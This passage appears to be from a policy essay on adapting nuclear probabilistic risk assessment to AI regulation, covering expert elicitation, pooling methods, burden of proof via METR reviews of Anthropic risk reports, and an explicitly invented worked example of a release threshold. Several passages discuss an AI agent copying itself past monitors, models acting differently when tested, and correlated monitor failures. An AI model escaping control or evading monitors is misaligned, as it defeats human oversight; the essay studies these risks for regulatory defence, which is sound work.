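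Deliberate attacks can have a measurable frequency if there are enough of them. Insurers and police count ransomware attacks every year, although many victims never report them. For rare attacks, the NRC doesn't rely on a frequency and instead defines a "design basis threat", an attacker of specified strength whom a plant's guards must be able to defeat. AI regulators could do the same, for example by requiring safeguards to withstand a month of attempts by a skilled criminal group.

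For dangers with no attacker, such as a system that escapes its developer's control, Wisakanto and colleagues propose a coarser method. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then assign likelihood and severity to broad bands, for example a factor of ten wide, and write down their assumptions.

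This may reveal hazards that assessors would miss by starting from familiar scenarios, and the bands don't suggest more precision than the evidence supports. But assessors can disagree about the right band as much as about a number. Splitting a risk into steps therefore carries over well to cyberattacks and other misuse with known steps. For loss of control, it mainly helps people see where they disagree.

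### Learning from near-misses

The NRC can score near-misses because plants report their faults and a PRA links each fault to an accident. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act are beginning to provide similar reports for AI by requiring developers to report some incidents. But the 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that existing records are patchy. Developers tend to publicise successes, and databases of software flaws don't usually record whether AI helped to exploit them. Participants suggested a confidential reporting channel like the one NASA runs for aviation, and legal protection for people who disclose a danger in good faith.

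Reporting near misses is worth adopting for AI now, although there is not yet a model for scoring them as the NRC would. Suppose an AI agent tries to copy itself to an outside computer, and one monitor misses the attempt but a second stops it. To score this, an analyst needs the probability that the second monitor would have failed too, and the probability that an escaped copy would have caused a catastrophe. Testers can measure how often a monitor fails, but nobody has data on what an escaped copy would do.

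Without such scores, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about a new model. If people have used a model for three months without one, a Jeffreys prior gives a mean rate of 0.5 / 0.25, or two catastrophes a year, which is useless as an estimate. Counting conversations instead of time gives the same rate. If there were a billion conversations in those three months, the mean is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ catastrophes per conversation, which is again two a year at four billion conversations a year.

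An analyst can lengthen the record by adding earlier models, which assumes that the old and new models are exchangeable. Anthropic argues similarly from experience with its earlier models that its newer ones are unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. This experience is reasonable evidence if the new models resemble the old ones, but it is weaker after a large jump in ability. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument.

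AI testers have an advantage over nuclear analysts because they can repeat a simulated attack as often as their budget allows, while no one can repeatedly melt reactor cores to study the results. However, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is not a concern when testing a reactor pump.

### Asking experts about systems that change within months

A four-year study of earthquakes remains useful because the hazard changes slowly, but AI systems change within months, so a slow study of a particular model would be out of date by the time it was published. SaferAI therefore asks its experts about levels of ability rather than particular models. They estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if its AI could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty and no harder. When a new model appears, analysts can test it and look up the corresponding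 estimate.

This is a good solution, but the tests become outdated quickly too. One of SaferAI's two tests was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of them in late 2025. By July 2026, about seven months after the estimates came out, the leading score was about 93 percent, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as too easy.

Experts who know both AI and the hazard are also hard to recruit. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for one ransomware scenario, and nine took part. The scenario required 50 estimates from each of them. They gave ranges and reasons, discussed them in a workshop, and revised their answers.

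The results resemble those of nuclear panels. Experts whose estimates are far from their colleagues' should usually give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine experts, with an average of 0.38, so some were probably overconfident. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

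For the remaining eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of five professionals whose profiles it had written. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the estimated increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The simulated experts' answers also varied less than the human experts' did, and sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites another study in which simulated and human ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately.

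Five simulated experts based on one model are closer to one expert than to five, so their agreement doesn't justify much confidence. Participants in the workshop also worried that AI systems would be helping to estimate their own danger. Simulated experts are useful for finding which of a thousand numbers a human panel should estimate, but a regulator shouldn't use them to set a limit.

Structured elicitation carries over if organisers repeat it when the evidence changes. The workshop participants generally preferred to update risk models after events such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, and not only at fixed intervals.

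### Publishing results under several pooling methods

AI analysts could adopt this practice immediately, since it only requires keeping each expert's answers separate. SaferAI already does this and combines the answers in an equally weighted mixture. For the human panel on ransomware, the mean of the combined distribution was above the 75th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, that happens only when the mean is at least 2.5 times the median, so a reader who saw only the median would see a considerably lower estimate.

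The workshop also favoured building several risk models of the same danger and comparing them. Two models may give different estimates of the total harm but show the same safeguard reducing it most, which is often enough for a decision. Matching results are less informative if the models rely on the same tests and few experts, as the earthquake studies showed.

Whoever writes the limit has to say in advance which result counts. Otherwise a developer can publish five results and argue from the lowest.

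### Comparing the mean with a limit

The NRC's use of the mean depends on a distribution that includes the main uncertainties, and the distributions in SaferAI's cyber models don't always include them. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the expected harm, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder attackers. The experts also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI baseline, which lowered the mean. A plant owner can likewise lower the mean accident frequency by reporting a smaller error factor.

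Murray and colleagues also say their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme losses account for much of it. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Anterola and colleagues went further and compared an estimate with a limit. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. For a limit they used $1 billion, a figure borrowed from SB 53. To stay below it, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them. (The NRC's rule of 0.1 percent of existing risk would give a stricter limit of $500 million.)

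They present the limit as an illustration, for good reasons. The $1 billion figure in SB 53 refers to a single incident, while their total covers a year of attacks, and 73 percent of it comes from phishing and other low-skill crime. They assumed most of the other inputs themselves and used single values instead of distributions. They also left out the benefits of AI to defenders.

The conclusion about public access holds under some large changes to the estimate. Even if defensive AI cancelled all the added low-skill crime, $18 billion would remain, which is still above the limit. But the full $67.9 billion is 68 times the limit, so a hundredfold overestimate would reverse the conclusion. Human and simulated experts already differ by more than a factor of ten. For access restricted to vetted customers, the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

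The threshold Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on these dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model could complete the whole 32-step attack with a fixed computing budget. To allow for chance, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This gives no protection against chance, because a single success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero.

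The outcome therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts would cross the threshold in 40 percent of ten-attempt tests and in 92 percent of fifty-attempt tests. A model with no successes in ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Anterola and colleagues rightly want the number of attempts fixed beforehand, but it should also be much larger than ten.

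Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin for any operational threshold. Sophisticated attacks have been too rare in modern times to provide a baseline, and no accepted test covers every stage from planning to release. Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model improves people's written plans, show how unreliable a threshold would be. Claude Opus 4.5 improved scores by a factor of 1.97, just short of the 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. The trials were small, and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues abandoned expected harm as the measure and proposed a limit on speed, which would be crossed if progress were at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

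In principle, the mean is the right statistic for AI for the same reason as in nuclear regulation. For now, analysts can use it to compare cyber risks with each other. For catastrophes, the mean would depend almost entirely on the highest values, which are also the least known. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths contributes 8,000 expected deaths, sixteen times as many as a 1 percent chance of 50,000 deaths.

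### Bounding what nobody can estimate

A bounding calculation works for a reactor because the fuel contains a known amount of radioactive material and engineers can work out the worst release. No one can calculate a similar limit for the total harm from AI. The workshop participants warned that many AI risk models behave like lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. SaferAI, for instance, sets the probability of routes to harm that its model doesn't list to zero for simplicity. A regulator who wants assurance needs an upper bound, so a low total from such a model doesn't show that a system is safe.

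Developers can still make pessimistic assumptions about what a system can do. In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its biological threshold although it had no definitive evidence, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. Each then had to apply the stronger safeguards without first estimating how often anyone would attempt an attack. Assuming a dangerous capability in this way is much like assuming a design-basis event, and this form of bounding carries over best.

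An analyst can also use an attack's hardest step to bound its chance of success. If one necessary step succeeds at most once in a thousand attempts, the whole attack can't succeed more often, however much AI helps with the rest. Physical laboratory work currently sets such a bound for biological weapons, but Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories and design tools are weakening it. The bound also has to cover every way of completing the step. An attacker with three independent routes that each work one time in ten has a 27 percent chance of completing it.

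Nuclear analysts can't list every hazard either, so regulators require defence in depth. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and finance, combine probability estimates with some fixed guarantees. They argue that AI should do the same, but that developers can't yet offer strong guarantees about systems whose inner workings they don't understand. That is true of guarantees about how a system behaves, but a developer can still limit what it can reach, for example by running it on computers with no outside connection.

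Layers of protection help only if they don't fail together, but copies of one AI model share its weaknesses. If two monitors are copies of the same model, the second may miss the same attacks as the first. A trick that defeats one copy can also defeat millions of others the same day.

Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so analysts can treat them as a single component, as they do for a design defect in a reactor fleet. The developer has an advantage over reactor owners because it can correct within hours every copy it runs, but it can't correct copies the public has downloaded.

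### Making the developer prove its case

The NRC can put the burden of proof on a plant's owner because it can see the evidence, has engineers to check it, and can refuse the request. Outside reviewers of AI have some of the access and expertise but no power to refuse. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provided the best examples when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in 2026.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had to show only that Anthropic had not made its case, not that the models were dangerous, which is how the burden of proof should work.

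In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing from the review.

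Anthropic's claims are harder to check because it states probabilities in words. In the report, it calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 percent and "somewhat likely" means 55 to 75 percent, the chance that such misalignment exists and the harm would not be mitigated is between 0.25 and 4.5 percent. Readers can't tell where in that range Anthropic's estimate falls.

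METR had much more access for two reports in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. So even with good access, a reviewer could not settle whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

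METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but other experts can't check the reasoning. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could at least have a second team examine it in confidence.

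These reviews depend on the developers' consent, as did METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Touzet and colleagues outline a stronger scheme, in which the law would require developers to model their risks and independent experts would audit those risk models before a regulator allowed release. Some workshop participants likewise wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them. They also warned that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it.

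The burden of proof can carry over to AI only if a regulator has the power to refuse approval. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, but not for missing a standard that applies to every company.

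## A worked example: an AI threshold with five conflicting estimates

Suppose a regulator can refuse the release of an AI system, and five experts give estimates of how often the system would help cause a catastrophe that differ by up to a factor of 10,000. The event, the experts and all their numbers are invented, and the limit is arbitrary.

### The event, the limit and the estimates

The regulator starts by defining the event as a single attack in which someone uses any of the developer's AI systems against the computers that control a power grid or water supply, and more than 50 people die. The 50-death threshold comes from California's SB 53. Leaving out that law's other criteria, injuries and financial damage, makes the experts' task easier.

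The definition also has to state how much the AI must have contributed to an attack. If one expert counts every attack in which the attackers used AI to write an email, and another counts only attacks that would have failed without AI, their estimates can differ widely even if they expect the same attacks. Here the regulator counts only attacks that would have failed, or that nobody would have tried, without the AI.

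The limit is 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) per year for all the developer's systems together. Before seeing any estimates, the regulator announces that it will compare the arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates with this limit, and weight the experts equally unless it publishes a reason not to.

The experts answer in two rounds with a discussion in between, as in the procedure that Murray and colleagues used for cyberattacks. The question is how often the event would happen with no safeguards, meaning that the AI helps with any request and nobody monitors its use. These are the answers from the second round:

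| Expert | Frequency (per year) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁶ | Operators could run the equipment by hand before anyone died |
| B | 10⁻⁵ | Attackers would need detailed knowledge of the particular plant |
| C | 10⁻⁴ | Governments could do it, but they would use their own tools |
| D | 10⁻³ | Amateurs would try 20 times a year, with a 1 in 20,000 chance each time |
| E | 10⁻² | Skilled criminals would try 20 times a year, with a 1 in 2,000 chance each time |

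Each figure is the mean of that expert's distribution. If the figures were medians instead, with an error factor of 30, the means would be 8.5 times the figures given. Experts A to D alone would then average 2.4 × 10⁻³, and the system would fail the threshold whatever Expert E's estimate was.

Real forecasts of AI-related catastrophes can be almost as far apart. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records how likely it was that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 percent. A quarter of the forecasts were at or below 0.005 percent and a quarter were at or above 1 percent, so even the middle half spanned a factor of 200.

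### One expert decides the result

The arithmetic mean of the five estimates is

(10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ + 10⁻²) / 5 = 2.2 × 10⁻³ per year

which is more than twice the limit. Other ways of combining them give different answers:

| Method | Frequency (per year) | Against the limit of 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, or median | 10⁻⁴ | Passes |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | Fails |
| Arithmetic mean without Expert E | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | Passes |

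Under the rule that the regulator announced, the system fails.

Expert E accounts for 90 percent of the arithmetic mean. Leaving out any other expert keeps it above 2.5 × 10⁻³, so the regulator should spend most of its time on E's reasons. E's estimate would have to fall below

5 × 10⁻³ − 1.1 × 10⁻³ = 3.9 × 10⁻³ per year

for the system to pass. At 20 attempts a year, that means a chance of success below about 1 in 5,100 per attempt instead of 1 in 2,000.

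Experts D and E agree on the number of attempts but disagree about who would make them. The regulator can look for evidence on that, for example in police reports or the developer's records of abusive accounts. It doesn't have to be sure of the answer, because the mean is within the limit if it gives E's view a probability below about 7 percent and divides the rest equally among the other four. But it would have to publish a reason for departing from equal weights other than that E is an outlier.

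The regulator could also commission a test, after asking E which result would bring the estimate below 3.9 × 10⁻³. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters a similar question about a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. If a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. In the completed trial, 5.2 percent of the novices with AI finished the main tasks, against 6.6 percent of those without it. The median forecaster had expected 27 and 12 percent, but learning the results lowered the median forecast of an outbreak only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If E says that no likely test result would lower the estimate enough, the test can't settle the decision and the regulator shouldn't pay for it.

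### Requiring a safeguard

The regulator can also leave the dispute unsettled. It can take E's figure of 10⁻² as a bound and require a safeguard that fails at most one time in ten:

10⁻² × 0.1 = 10⁻³ per year

The system then meets the limit whichever expert is right, provided the safeguard works that well against the attackers E has in mind. This requirement is stricter than the rule about the mean. Under that rule, a safeguard that worked equally well against all attackers could fail 45 percent of the time and still bring the mean of 2.2 × 10⁻³ down to the limit.

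E's estimate is the highest of the five, but it is uncertain too, so the true value could be higher. If the estimate has an error factor of 3, its 95th percentile is 2.4 × 10⁻², and a regulator who used that value would need a safeguard that fails no more than one time in 24.

Some experts think safeguards this effective are possible. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 biosecurity and biology specialists. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median rose to 1.25 percent. It fell back to 0.4 percent if developers also protected their models against attempts to bypass restrictions and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and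 orders. Going by these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but the regulator needs a measurement rather than a forecast.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a safeguard fails less than one time in ten, testers would have to attack it 29 times without success. The attempts would have to be independent, and the testers as skilled as real attackers.

### When the safeguard fails for the same reason

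Suppose that the developer installs a monitor that reads users' requests and closes suspicious accounts. Amateurs get past it 5 percent of the time, but skilled criminals get past it 50 percent of the time. The monitor therefore fails 5 percent of the time if any of Experts A to D is right, and 50 percent of the time if E is right:

| Expert | Frequency without the monitor (per year) | Chance that the monitor fails | Frequency with the monitor (per year) |
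|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁶ | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| B | 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| C | 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| D | 10⁻³ | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| E | 10⁻² | 50% | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Average | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 14% | 1.01 × 10⁻³ |

An analyst who multiplies the average frequency by the average chance of failure gets

2.2 × 10⁻³ × 0.14 = 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year

and the system passes easily. But the correct figure is the average of the last column, 1.01 × 10⁻³, and the system fails.

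Multiplying the averages treats the frequency of attacks and the weakness of the monitor as unrelated, although both depend on the attackers' skill. It mostly pairs E's high frequency with a monitor that works well, a combination no expert believes in. Analysts make the same kind of mistake when they draw separate failure rates for two identical valves.

Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Modelling every dependence is impractical, since ten inputs form 45 pairs. In this case only one pair matters, so the regulator can ask each expert how well the monitor would work if that expert's view were right. Separate medians, like those from the biosecurity survey, don't show whether the specialists who feared an epidemic most also trusted the safeguards least.

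The result is only 1 percent above the limit. If skilled criminals got past the monitor 49 percent of the time instead of 50, the system would pass, and nobody can measure a difference that small. An AI regulator could sensibly examine such a close result more carefully, as NRC staff do. It could also look at the bound again. If E is right, the frequency with the monitor is 5 × 10⁻³, five times the limit. A developer that tested the monitor only against amateurs would have measured a 5 percent failure rate and concluded that it met the one-in-ten requirement.

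The developer could add another safeguard, but it should not share the monitor's weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI behave as intended and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared. They recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail under different conditions, even if each is less reliable on its own.

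In this example, the developer might check customers' identities. The regulator should have skilled testers try to get past the identity check and the monitor in the same attack, because separate tests would miss a weakness that the two share. If one in five of the attacks that get past the monitor also get past the identity check, the two safeguards fail together in 10 percent of skilled attacks, which meets the one-in-ten requirement even if E is right.

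### The decision record

The regulator should write down enough for someone else to check the decision and to notice when it no longer holds:

| Entry | In this example |
|---|---|
| Event | One attack on power or water controls that kills more than 50 people and depends on any of the developer's AI systems |
| Goal | An arithmetic mean of no more than 10⁻³ a year, fixed before the experts gave their estimates |
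| Individual estimates | Five figures from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², with each expert's reasons and estimates from both rounds |
| Results without safeguards | Geometric mean 10⁻⁴; arithmetic mean 2.2 × 10⁻³, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ without Expert E |
| Results with the monitor | Geometric mean 7.9 × 10⁻⁶; arithmetic mean 1.01 × 10⁻³ |
| Deciding assumption | Skilled criminals would attempt such attacks, and would get past the monitor half the time |
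| Decision | No release with the monitor alone; release allowed if the identity check also passes the joint test |
| What would reopen it | A more capable system, a new way past both safeguards, or good evidence about who is attempting such attacks |

A reader who has the estimates from both rounds can see how far the experts moved. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of an outbreak covered a much narrower range in their second survey. By then the forecasters had seen both the trial results and each other's predictions, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence.

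Drouin and colleagues expect a plant owner to explain why it left any part of its PRA out of an application. Here the regulator should record that it considered only attacks that people start. An attack that an AI system launched on a power grid on its own would be a separate event and need its own estimate.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted risk modellers to list the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, so that the modellers can see which assumptions new information undermines. The conditions for reopening a decision should therefore be observable events. In the biosecurity survey, the median specialist thought the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent once AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most respondents expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model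 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A regulator that had planned to review its decision in 2030 would have done so five years late.
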